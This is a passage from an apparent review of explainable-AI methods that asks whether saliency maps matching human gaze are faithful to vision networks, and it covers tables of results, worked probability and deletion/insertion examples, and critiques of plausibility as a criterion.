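Stefani and colleagues varied both the network and the explainer. For the convolutional network, ResNet-50, they used Grad-CAM and two related methods that weight the same grids differently. Score-CAM weights each grid by the category's score when only the area marked by the grid stays visible, and Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the score drops when the grid is removed. They used one explainer for each of the other networks, ViTLRP for the vision transformer and MambaLRP for the Vision Mamba. Both trace the score back through the layers.

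They measured agreement with CC, chi-square similarity and Jensen-Shannon similarity. Jensen-Shannon similarity averages the two maps, measures how far each map diverges from that average, and subtracts the result from 1, so identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. Like SIM, it treats each map as a distribution that sums to 1. The table shows the results for test pictures and each network's accuracy on the X-rays.

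| Network and explainer | CC, birds | CC, faces | CC, X-rays | Jensen-Shannon, X-rays | Chi-square, X-rays | Accuracy, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 78.5% |
| Transformer, ViTLRP | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 81.3% |
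| Frozen transformer, ViTLRP | 0.57 | 0.28 | -0.04 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 73.8% |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.13 | -0.11 | -0.01 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 63.6% |

On faces, the CC was about 0.7 even though people and the convolutional network focused on different features. People looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, whereas the network's maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. Stefani and colleagues suspect that the network relies too heavily on the shape of the mouth. The CC was presumably high because both maps are smooth and cover the middle of the face.

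#### Right region or no region?

Stefani and colleagues believe that the Mamba maps mark the right region of the X-rays with the wrong intensities, but nearly flat maps could also overlap with gaze without correlating with it. One can test their reading by working out what CC the maps would then have. Suppose that both maps are zero outside a shared region, which covers a fraction $f$ of the picture, and that their intensities inside it are unrelated. If the standard deviation inside the region is $v$ times the mean in both maps, then, for moderate $v$,

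$$\text{chi-square similarity} \approx 1 - v^2, \qquad \mathrm{CC} = \frac{1-f}{1-f+v^2}$$

A chi-square similarity of 0.87 gives $v^2 \approx 0.13$. CC would then be about 0.80 if the region covered half of the X-ray, and about 0.44 even if it covered 90%, because the blank area outside the region counts as agreement. CC approaches zero only as the region grows to fill the whole X-ray, at which point the explanation no longer singles out a region.

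The spread of the scores also suggests that the Mamba maps cover most of the image. Their chi-square similarity had a standard deviation of 0.023 across the X-rays, compared with 0.36 for Grad-CAM. A map that covers nearly the whole image will overlap with gaze by a similar amount every time, while the overlap will vary more for a map that marks a particular place. Stefani and colleagues, however, describe the Mamba heatmaps as extremely localized. Both could be true if a few bright pixels stand out to the eye while most of the map's total intensity lies in a faint background. I expect a flat map would score at least as well as MambaLRP on these X-rays.

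The overlap also looks suspicious when compared with the agreement between radiologists. *Eyes on the Image* (2025), which concerns training X-ray models on gaze, reports a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.45 between radiologists. The Mamba maps' similarity of 0.82 corresponds to a divergence of 0.18. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the least accurate of the networks matches a radiologist much more closely than another radiologist does. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different recordings, but broad, smooth maps are a more believable reason for the high similarity than superhuman agreement.

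The same paper calls a Pearson correlation of 0.20 to 0.40 acceptable in radiology. Score-CAM's correlation of 0.35 on the X-rays is within that range, and Grad-CAM's 0.15 is below it. The paper cites Jacob Cohen's 1988 statistics textbook for the range, but the textbook is about behavioural research in general, so the range can't replace a baseline from the same X-rays.

#### The frozen transformer

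Stefani and colleagues also trained a version of the transformer in which they froze nearly all the weights learned from ordinary photographs and trained only the final classification layer and one summary token on the X-rays. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%, but Jensen-Shannon similarity with the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65 and chi-square similarity from 0.08 to 0.56. They conclude that freezing can make explanations in medical imaging more stable and meaningful, with some loss of accuracy.

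CC fell from 0.16 to -0.04, which does not support the first half of that conclusion. As with the Mamba maps, more overlap without correlation suggests the maps became more spread out. On birds and faces, freezing lowered agreement with gaze on all three measures. The drop was larger on faces, where CC fell from 0.46 to 0.28 and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 70.2%.

The conflict with accuracy matters because medical researchers often use gaze to validate a model. *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, a systematic review, holds that strong alignment between saliency maps and gaze validates the interpretability of a prediction. On these X-rays, validating networks by how well their saliency maps overlap with gaze would favour the one that made the most mistakes.

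### Maps that are built like gaze maps

Spread-out maps also did best in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, a study of image-captioning models. The researchers trained four models on the same data, pairing each of two kinds of image encoder with a transformer text decoder and with an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word. They compared each model's attention weights with the gaze of 49 people who described the same 200 pictures aloud.

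Models with the LSTM decoder reached 81% to 89% of the average agreement between one person and another, and those with the transformer decoder reached 47% to 74%. The LSTM maps were more diffuse than the transformer maps, but blur alone doesn't explain the gap, because the order stayed the same after the researchers applied the best amount of Gaussian blur for each model. The comparison also favored the transformers, because the researchers represented each one by whichever of its 32 attention heads (parallel sets of weights) best matched human gaze.

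The LSTM models scored best against gaze, but their maps changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The gaze maps of the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.66, while the models' maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75 for the LSTMs and about 0.35 for the transformers.

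The opposite mismatch can occur when gaze maps are sparse. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, the eye-tracking software left most of each gaze map blank, while the explainer, which covers up one patch of the picture at a time, gave positive values to many more pixels. The researchers warn that this unequal coverage can make a comparison unreliable. An explainer could score poorly on data like this just because it assigns small values to many places.

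*FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) introduces an explainer whose maps have nearly the same form as gaze maps. It blurs the picture outside a round window, then uses gradients to move the window to where it most helps the network recognize the category. It repeats this several times, keeping part of what earlier windows revealed, and puts a Gaussian blob at each stopping point. The explanation map is the sum of these blobs.

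*Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper, reports how FovEx and six other explainers scored against free-viewing gaze on the MIT1003 photographs when applied to a vision transformer.

| Explainer | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| RISE | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.620 | 0.670 |
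| GAE | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.558 |
| Class embedding projection | 0.123 | 0.532 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.037 | 0.509 |

Panda and colleagues take FovEx's lead as a sign that it can narrow the gap between how humans and machines interpret pictures. A simpler explanation may be the form of FovEx's maps, which the researchers did not test by giving the rival maps a similar blur. They also did not score a central blob for comparison. The results are also harder to interpret because people looked at these photographs without any task, while each explanation concerned one category.

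In faithfulness tests on ImageNet pictures with the same transformer, FovEx had the best insertion score (0.840), but its deletion score (0.240) was worse than that of every other method except a control that explained a random category. Panda and colleagues point out that FovEx looks for regions that are enough for the network to recognize the category, which insertion rewards. Removing those regions does not necessarily impair recognition the most.

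Meaningful Perturbation alters the picture, as RISE does, and the two came second and third on NSS. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a corrected version of RISE resembled human attention more closely than Grad-CAM did, a result also described in the commentary *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research*. These are only two studies, but they used different pictures and viewing tasks.

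### Heatmaps that a model writes on request

Some heatmaps in recent gaze comparisons are not explanations. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) compared what they call GPT-4o's "risk heatmaps" with the gaze of ten students. The students looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and public spaces for ten seconds each, expecting to be asked later which ones they liked most and least.

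The researchers sent each picture to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with a prompt asking it to predict where people would look during ten seconds of free viewing. The prompt asked for high weights on faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text, and for a mild preference for the centre. The model returned 20 to 25 weighted points as text. A script then drew a disk at each point and blurred the result to make the heatmap.

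CC with gaze averaged 0.515 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the pictures. With the same prompt, Gemini Pro reached 0.571, Gemini Flash 0.514 and Claude 0.425. Unlike the SALICON results, these figures pass the NSS check easily, with NSS between 1.9 and 2.0 times CC for all four models. The results again include no score for a central blob, which matters more than usual because the prompt specified a centre preference.

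These scores measure how well the models predict gaze. They are not evidence about the models' internal processing, because the researchers used no gradients, attention weights or altered pictures, and there was no decision to explain. GPT-4o could name the places where people tend to look without relying on those places for anything. Wang and Vallejo suggest that the agreement may reflect a human-like tendency to prioritize threats, which the model could have learned from its training data. That is hard to judge because the prompt included an instruction to give hazards a high weight. They note that testing it would require matched pictures with and without the risk.

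In *From Scene to Object* (2026), a driving study, 20 people with varied driving experience judged whether heatmaps looked human. Sixty heatmaps showed real drivers' attention, and 60 came from a model trained to predict it. Participants accepted 88% of the model's heatmaps as human but only 56% of the real ones, perhaps because the model's were tidier. Real gaze includes stray glances and measurement error. This result complicates using gaze to measure plausibility, because the map that matches gaze best may not be the one people find most convincing.

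### Explainers differ less than pictures do

For a given network, changing the explanation method usually changes the mean CC by less than the standard deviation of CC across images. The table shows both figures for the studies by Ayyar and colleagues and by Stefani and colleagues.

| Pictures and network | Explainers | Lowest and highest average CC | Difference | Standard deviation over pictures |
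|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, transformer | 7 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| SALICON, transformer | 7 | 0.55 to 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

With 5,794 test photographs of birds, Grad-CAM's small lead of 0.04 over Score-CAM is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead is little help in choosing an explainer for a particular photograph. If the two sets of scores were normally distributed and unrelated, Grad-CAM would score higher on about 58% of the photographs. The true figure could be higher, because the same photographs are probably easy or hard for both methods.

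SIM separates the explainers a little more clearly on the buildings, where their average scores differ by up to 0.12 and the standard deviations are 0.05 to 0.08. Much of that difference comes from the low scores of AttnLRP and Grad-CAM.

The ranking of explainers on one set of pictures does not reliably hold on another. Score-CAM had the lowest CC of the three ResNet-50 explainers on birds and the highest on faces and X-rays. For the seven explainers on the transformer, the rank correlation between results on buildings and on SALICON is 0.52 for CC and 0.25 for SIM. AttnLRP causes most of the disagreement on SIM. Without it, the SIM rank correlation is 0.83, and RFEM-Class comes first on both sets of pictures.

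An explainer's rank also depends on the network and on which other explainers are tested. Grad-CAM had the highest CC in Ayyar and colleagues' 2021 test of convolutional networks on the Mexican buildings and the lowest in their 2025 test of a transformer on the same set, but its score hardly changed (0.397 and 0.388).

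## Whether agreement with human attention shows that an explanation is faithful

People who classify a picture look at the things that matter for the classification. A network that classifies accurately uses the same things. A faithful explanation map marks what the network used, so it should resemble a map of where people looked.

So far the argument supports only the prediction that faithful maps will match gaze. Researchers who grade explainers by gaze want to infer faithfulness from a match, and for that they also need to assume that unfaithful maps usually don't match. If unfaithful maps often match too, a match is poor evidence of faithfulness.

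Zhukov and colleagues limit the argument to correctly classified pictures, which makes the premise about the network more believable. If a network labels hundreds of varied lighthouse photographs correctly, it is probably using the lighthouse, and there is reason to doubt an explainer that keeps marking the sky.

Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, published two years earlier, rule out both the argument and the restriction. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a correct explanation for a map to match. They want to explain wrong predictions too, and warn that tests based on correct labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should do.

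This shows that faithfulness can't be defined as matching human gaze. A match could still be evidence of faithfulness if the premises about people, networks and unfaithful maps hold. Experiments can test each premise.

### Four combinations of network and map

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built a set of pictures that illustrates the problem. Each picture shows a piece of clothing on a photographic background, and the network must name the clothing. In one version, a coloured square in the upper-left corner indicates the category in a fixed share of the training pictures. A network can learn to use either the clothing or the square, even if people look at the clothing.

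| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the clothing | marks the clothing, high gaze score | high score if it marks the clothing anyway, otherwise low |
| Network uses the square | marks the square, low gaze score | high score if it marks the clothing, otherwise low |

A faithful map of a network that uses the square gets a low score, and so does an unfaithful map of a network that uses the clothing. The first map reveals a fault in the network and the second is wrong, but you can't tell which is which from a low score. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, likewise notes that when an explanation looks unreasonable, either the model or the explainer may be at fault. High scores are also ambiguous, since a map that marks the clothing can score well even if the network uses the square. That combination is probably the most harmful, because a user would conclude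 that the network is fine.

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) present a similar table under the heading "The Pitfall of Plausibility". They conclude that plausibility scores are unfair to a faithful explainer whenever the model does something people wouldn't expect. Their table gives a low score to unfaithful maps of human-like models, which is too optimistic because, as they note, an edge detector can mark the object without any information about the model.

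Wang and Wang demonstrate the unfairness on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. This model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the products explain its score exactly. They changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed the same amount to every digit's score, and more than any other pixel. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation's score on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies inside a box around the object, fell from 100% to 0%.

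The fall is so large because the pointing game uses only the highest point. CC and SIM use the whole map and would fall much less if the corner pixel were only slightly above the next-highest point. One can also object that a pixel that raises all ten scores equally doesn't affect which digit the model chooses, so an explanation of the decision should leave it out.

### A hypothetical calculation

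Suppose that half of all maps are faithful, that faithful maps get a high gaze score 60% of the time, and that unfaithful maps do so 50% of the time. These numbers are invented. After a high score, the probability that the map is faithful is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.50} \approx 0.55$$

So a high score moves even odds only to about 55%. A low score moves them to 44%.

The 60% could be an average over two kinds of network. Perhaps 60% of networks use the parts of an image that people use, and faithful maps of those networks score high 90% of the time. Faithful maps of the other networks score high only 15% of the time. The overall rate for faithful maps is then 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. Anyone who knows which kind of network they have can learn more from the score.

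| What researchers know | Faithful maps that score high | Unfaithful maps that score high | Probability of faithfulness after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| The network uses what people use | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| The network uses something else | 15% | 50% | 23% | 63% |
| The network uses what people use, and unfaithful maps rarely match | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

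If the network relies on different parts of the image than people do, a high score is evidence that the map is unfaithful. Even if it relies on the same parts, a high score is only weak evidence that the map is faithful when half of the unfaithful maps also score high.

More pictures don't necessarily help, because an explainer that traces the outlines of objects does so in every picture. Ten high scores may therefore be hardly more informative than one. If the pictures were independent tests, each high score would multiply the odds by 1.2, and ten would raise the probability to 86%.

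### Do people look at what matters?

If they do, other people should be able to recognize a picture from the places they looked at. Müller, Thoß and colleagues at the Dresden University of Technology tested this in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024), using 60 photographs from the group's earlier gaze study. They blacked out all but the highest-ranked 5% of each photograph. The ranking came from gaze, polygons people had drawn around the relevant area, Grad-CAM, or XRAI, an explainer that scores connected regions instead of single pixels.

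Participants saw a category name for one second, then an image fragment, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. In the harder version of the experiment, the wrong names were close alternatives, such as "wheat field" before a fragment of a desert. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining, a ResNet-152 that classifies images into 365 categories. Its top-5 accuracy is the share of fragments for which the right category was among its five highest-scoring categories. The objects in the table are lighthouses and windmills.

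| Source of the fragment | People's errors, all pictures | People's errors, objects | Network's top-5 accuracy, all pictures | Network's top-5 accuracy, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 7.7% | 4.0% | 13% | 35% |
| Drawings | 7.8% | 4.2% | 32% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0% | 15.0% | 15% | 30% |
| XRAI | 14.4% | 7.5% | 17% | 50% |

People made few errors with the gaze fragments, so the places people look at contain enough information to recognize a picture. This supports the premise about people, though participants only had to check a name and would have been right half the time by guessing.

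The network did worst with the gaze fragments. Müller and colleagues suspect that this was because of the fragments' format, rather than because the network needs different information. The fragments were often scattered blobs with sharp edges. The drawings showed largely the same content in a more connected form, and the network did far better with them.

The drawings contained no information about the network, yet the network recognized more objects from them than from the fragments the explainers had chosen. If this were a test of faithfulness, people's drawings would be more faithful to the network than Grad-CAM or XRAI. The explainers may have missed what the network used. The network's response to a small fragment on a black background may also be a poor guide to how it classifies a whole photograph. With fragments of this size, from any source, it did not classify a single office or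 dining room correctly.

Some of the results support inferring faithfulness from gaze. Grad-CAM's fragments of objects worked badly for both people and the network, and so did XRAI's fragments of landscapes. If this pattern were general, a score based on people would provide some information about the network. But it did not hold for rooms when the researchers enlarged the fragments shown to the network. People had made the most errors on rooms with XRAI's fragments (16.2%, against 6.0% with Grad-CAM's), but the network did best with XRAI's once about a quarter of the picture was visible. The participants never saw the larger fragments, so the comparison is not quite fair.

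### Accurate networks that use other things

A correct answer does not guarantee that a network used what people use. Wang and Wang give an extreme example with an untrained VGG-16, which classified 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They altered each photograph slightly to raise the score of the correct category. People couldn't see the changes, but the untrained network then classified 99.96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for a trained network on the original photographs.

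Its Grad-CAM maps did not pick out the objects the way the trained network's maps did. Zhukov and colleagues' restriction to correct answers would keep nearly all of these pictures. Grad-CAM would then score poorly, although its maps may have been faithful to a network that had learned nothing about objects.

Nobody would use such a network, but shortcuts in training data have a similar effect. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet on the pictures with the coloured square, then tested it on the clothing alone and the square alone. It did better with the square alone, even when the square had matched the category in only half of the training pictures. When the square matched the category more often in training, accuracy rose on test pictures with the same shortcut and fell on test pictures with randomly assigned squares. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have given the highest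 scores to the networks that relied most on the square. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that saliency maps of such a network can be highly faithful precisely because they mark the square.

But some differences between people and networks don't lower the gaze score. Wang and Wang list texture among the things that networks use and people wouldn't expect. If a network recognizes an elephant by the texture of its skin, a faithful map will cover the same animal that people recognize by its shape. The map shows the location of the evidence but doesn't identify texture as the evidence. Another of Dembinsky and colleagues' shortcuts is a tint over the whole picture, which has no particular location for a map to mark.

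A network may also use good evidence that people do not look at. *GLIMPSE* (2025) introduces an explainer for models that answer questions about pictures, and discusses correct answers whose maps scored negatively for agreement with human attention. The maps marked, for example, the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. *GLIMPSE* concludes that the model used different but equally good clues. That may be right, but it assumes that the maps are faithful, and an unfaithful map could have got the same negative score.

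### Unfaithful maps that look right

An explainer can produce sensible-looking maps without using any information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanation maps depend on the model and its training data. The maps from some existing explainers depended on neither. The paper compares these explainers to an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture and needs no model or training.

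Edges tend to be dense on detailed objects, where people also look, so a blurred edge map would probably match gaze moderately well. Similarly, the vision-science model in the study by Das and colleagues agreed with people better than any question-answering network did.

A saliency map can depend on the network and still explain it poorly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with its variant Grad-CAM++ on a network that recognizes hand signs. Randomizing the network's last layers produced maps that no longer bore any relation to the hand, as expected if the maps depend on what the network has learned.

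The Grad-CAM++ maps stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM was more faithful on every measure. When only the area marked by Grad-CAM++ stayed visible, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average, because the maps left out context that the network used. Some of that fall may reflect how little of the image was left. Someone who expects a sign-reading network to use the fingers would probably find the Grad-CAM++ maps more convincing, even though they were less faithful.

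Changing the network, like changing the explainer, can make maps look more reasonable to people. Networks trained to withstand noise tend to produce such maps. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these maps are also more faithful by adding a faint copy of the map to the picture and measuring how much accuracy fell. One type of network did consistently better when explained with plain gradients, but better-looking maps were generally not more faithful.

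### Training a model to give human-looking explanations

Some researchers have trained a model's explanations to agree with people. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this with a network that reads a sentence and decides, for instance, whether one party in it feels positively or negatively about another. The network gives each word an attention weight, and these weights serve as the explanation. They added a penalty during training that pushed the weights towards the words human annotators had marked as the reason for the label.

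On the MPQA dataset, crowd workers compared the trained weights with those of an ordinary network about 700 times. They preferred the trained weights in 35% of cases and the ordinary ones in 18%, and the rest were ties. To find the word that mattered most to the network, the researchers then hid each word in turn and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. On average, this word ranked 17th by attention weight, and the words above it held 69% of the weight. With a random ranking, they would hold about half. The trained weights were more convincing to people but worse than chance at locating the most influential word.

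On a second dataset, GFBF, the same training improved both plausibility and faithfulness. When the network's answer was correct, the most influential word rose from about eighth place to second, and the share of weight on words ranked above it fell from 78% to 10%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain why the results differed from those on MPQA. The annotations averaged fewer than two words on GFBF but more than four on MPQA, where they often included words the network did not need.

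The test may also have contributed, since hiding one word changes little when the words around it give the same information. If long annotations are the problem, gaze maps could have the same problem, because they include many places the viewer didn't need to look at.

That 2019 experiment used a type of network that is now old, but Dembinsky and colleagues got similar results with their pictures in 2026. They tried several ways of steering a network towards the clothing. Some pushed its explanation maps towards a mask of the clothing, and others changed the training pictures, for example by showing the clothing alone.

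Steering the maps raised the share of importance inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average. On test pictures with random shortcuts, it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. So the networks whose maps gained the most plausibility were mostly not the ones whose behaviour changed most.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness by altering parts of the picture and checking whether the parts a map ranked highest affected the output most. In one case, they combined all their methods on a network trained with a highly reliable square. The network came to rely more on the clothing and less on the square. The maps also moved to the clothing but became less faithful, which the researchers attribute to the maps having moved further than the network had.

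These pictures are artificial and have object masks in place of gaze, and training on maps does sometimes change what a model uses. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a vision-language model rewarded for the alignment of its saliency maps. Noise in the foreground reduced its accuracy more than the original model's, and noise in the background reduced it less.

Stefani and colleagues keep gaze data out of training, which rules out one way for an unfaithful map to match human gaze. An unfaithful map can still match for other reasons, since even an edge detector, which uses no gaze data, can produce a map that resembles human gaze.

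### Plausibility as a goal in its own right

Some researchers value agreement with people whether or not it is evidence of faithfulness. Ayyar and colleagues argued in 2025 that plausibility is as important as faithfulness because people read the explanations. In their view, even an explanation that is not strictly faithful may give users valuable insights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists plausibility as a separate requirement, on the grounds that it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

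People may accept an explanation that is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation's accuracy has legal consequences. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also treats the possible deception of users as an ethical concern. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with the further worry that using plausibility as a criterion might encourage deception.

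Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) object to plausibility as a criterion altogether in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* The first version of their paper, *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, calls optimizing and evaluating explanations for plausibility "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective". "Always" seems too strong, because in the GFBF result, training towards human annotations made the attention weights much more faithful. But nobody could have inferred this from the plausibility of the weights, because plausibility also rose on MPQA.

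Ayyar and colleagues are right that faithfulness is not enough for a human reader, and some of the best evidence comes from Jacovi and Goldberg themselves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) studies text models in which one part selects some words and another part makes the decision from those words alone. The selected words therefore count as a faithful explanation.

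However, the selecting part could make the decision itself and pass it on through the pattern of its selections, for instance by choosing words near the start for one answer and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict such models' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one film-review model, their predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the model used the positions, but if it did, a user who read the selected words would misunderstand the decision even though the explanation was faithful.

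How people interpret a map matters, but a gaze score doesn't measure that. A map that shows a network using a corner square can be easy to understand and still get a low score. Among maps about equally faithful, it seems reasonable to prefer the one people find easiest to read. Using plausibility to make up for a lack of faithfulness is much harder to defend, at least when someone will act on the explanation.

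### When a match is good evidence

A match with gaze can be good evidence of faithfulness under these conditions:

1. Other tests show that the network relies on what people use. Dembinsky and colleagues' method of showing the network the object alone and the suspected shortcut alone is one such test, and it needs no explainer.
2. Unfaithful maps score clearly lower on the same pictures. Good candidates are a central blob, a blurred edge map, and the same explainer's map of a network with randomized weights.
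3. The viewers had the same task as the network, and the useful evidence occupies a small part of the picture. When one large object fills the frame, almost any map that covers it will match.
4. Nobody trained the network or adjusted the explainer to match human maps.

The first condition requires researchers to know roughly what the network uses before they can interpret a match, so the score is less useful for learning about the network and mainly tests the explainer. Passing this test is weak support for Zhukov and colleagues' hope that the explainer will also work on other pictures, because an explainer that always marks the most prominent object would pass too.

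A more demanding test would use two networks, one that relies on the object and one trained to rely on a shortcut elsewhere in the picture. A faithful explainer's maps should match human gaze for the first network but not for the second.

### What low agreement can mean

Müller and colleagues list three possible reasons for low agreement: the network doesn't use suitable parts of the picture, the explainer doesn't show what the network used, or people are mistaken about which parts matter most. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which concerns language models that explain their own answers, suggests a fourth reason, that several explanations can be valid at once, so comparison with a single human one may penalize a good explanation for being different.

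Wang and Wang attribute a mismatch to the model, since explanations are meant to reveal such mismatches. This is justified for their linear classifier because they knew its exact explanation. For a deep network, the explainer may just as well be the cause.

One way to find out is to hide the area the map marks and the area people looked at, first separately and then together. If only hiding the marked area lowers the network's score, the map was probably right and the network differs from people. If only hiding the area people looked at lowers it, the explainer probably missed what the network used. If the score falls only when both areas are hidden, either area is enough for the network, which may be what happened with the sports court and the players.

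## Testing faithfulness and plausibility on the same maps

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by hiding parts of a picture in the order an explanation map ranks them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the form most papers now use for the two standard versions of this test, deletion and insertion. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko wanted to score maps without human judgment, so that a map would not score lower for including the road when the network recognizes cars partly by the road.

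### Deletion and insertion by hand

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank all pixels by their value in the explanation map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a fill, such as plain grey, and record the probability the network gives to the category.
3. Continue down the ranking until the fill covers the whole picture.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the picture removed, and compute the area under the curve.

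A small area under the curve is good for deletion. Insertion restores the pixels in the same order to a blank or heavily blurred picture, and a large area is good for that test.

Suppose a picture has four equal regions, A to D, and the network gives the category a probability of 0.90. One map ranks the regions A, B, C, D. A second map puts B before A. With invented probabilities, the curves might look like this:

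| Share removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.265 |
| Deletion, B first | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.340 |
| Insertion, A first | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.698 |
| Insertion, B first | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.635 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, and each strip is the average of two neighbouring probabilities times its width. For the first row,

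$$0.25 \times (0.65 + 0.275 + 0.10 + 0.035) = 0.265$$

The first map does better on both tests because region A matters most to this network. Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which is 0.43 for the first map and 0.30 for the second.

Both areas depend only on how the map orders the pixels, so adding a constant to the map leaves them unchanged, though it can change the map's SIM a great deal. The drawback is that a map giving A nearly all the importance scores the same as one that puts A barely ahead of B. Zhukov and colleagues cite critics who would therefore correlate the importance values themselves with the changes in the network's score.

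The scores also need controls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM, against 0.211 for a random pixel order, and an insertion area of 0.888, against 0.605. It presents these results as confirmation that the network relies on the marked region. But any map that roughly covers the hand would probably beat a random order, so a central blob would be a stricter control.

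### The choice of fill

A picture with grey holes is unlike the network's training images, so when the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image. The fill can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch restored to a plain background may look like a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

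Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the fill matters. They ran more than 15 explainers on a ResNet-50, and the deletion ranking changed substantially from one fill to another. The insertion ranking was steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, as measured by the distance to the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. This is worrying because insertion may favour whichever explainer brings the picture close to the training data soonest.

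The problem arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take one pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight 1, and another with brightness 0.1 and weight 5. Turning them black lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.5, so the first pixel matters more. But adding noise to the second pixel changes the output five times as much as adding the same noise to the first. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but one shows the effect of blacking out a pixel and the other the effect of adding noise to it. Picard and colleagues prove that different explainers are optimal under the two fills.

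More realistic fills can put back the evidence that was deleted. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow, an image generator asked to fill in a deleted background will probably paint more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing, for each network, a fill image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. In their tests, this fill removed more information than the usual fills and stayed closer to the training data.

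Vision transformers allow a simpler remedy because they can skip the hidden patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends this and adds that it is not yet common in medical imaging. An alternative that takes more computation is to delete the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retrain, so that the network learns from images with missing pixels. According to the same paper, several explainers did hardly better than random rankings when Hooker and colleagues tried this. However, retraining can't be used to evaluate an individual map, and it produces a different network from the one being explained.

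### Tests that disagree with each other

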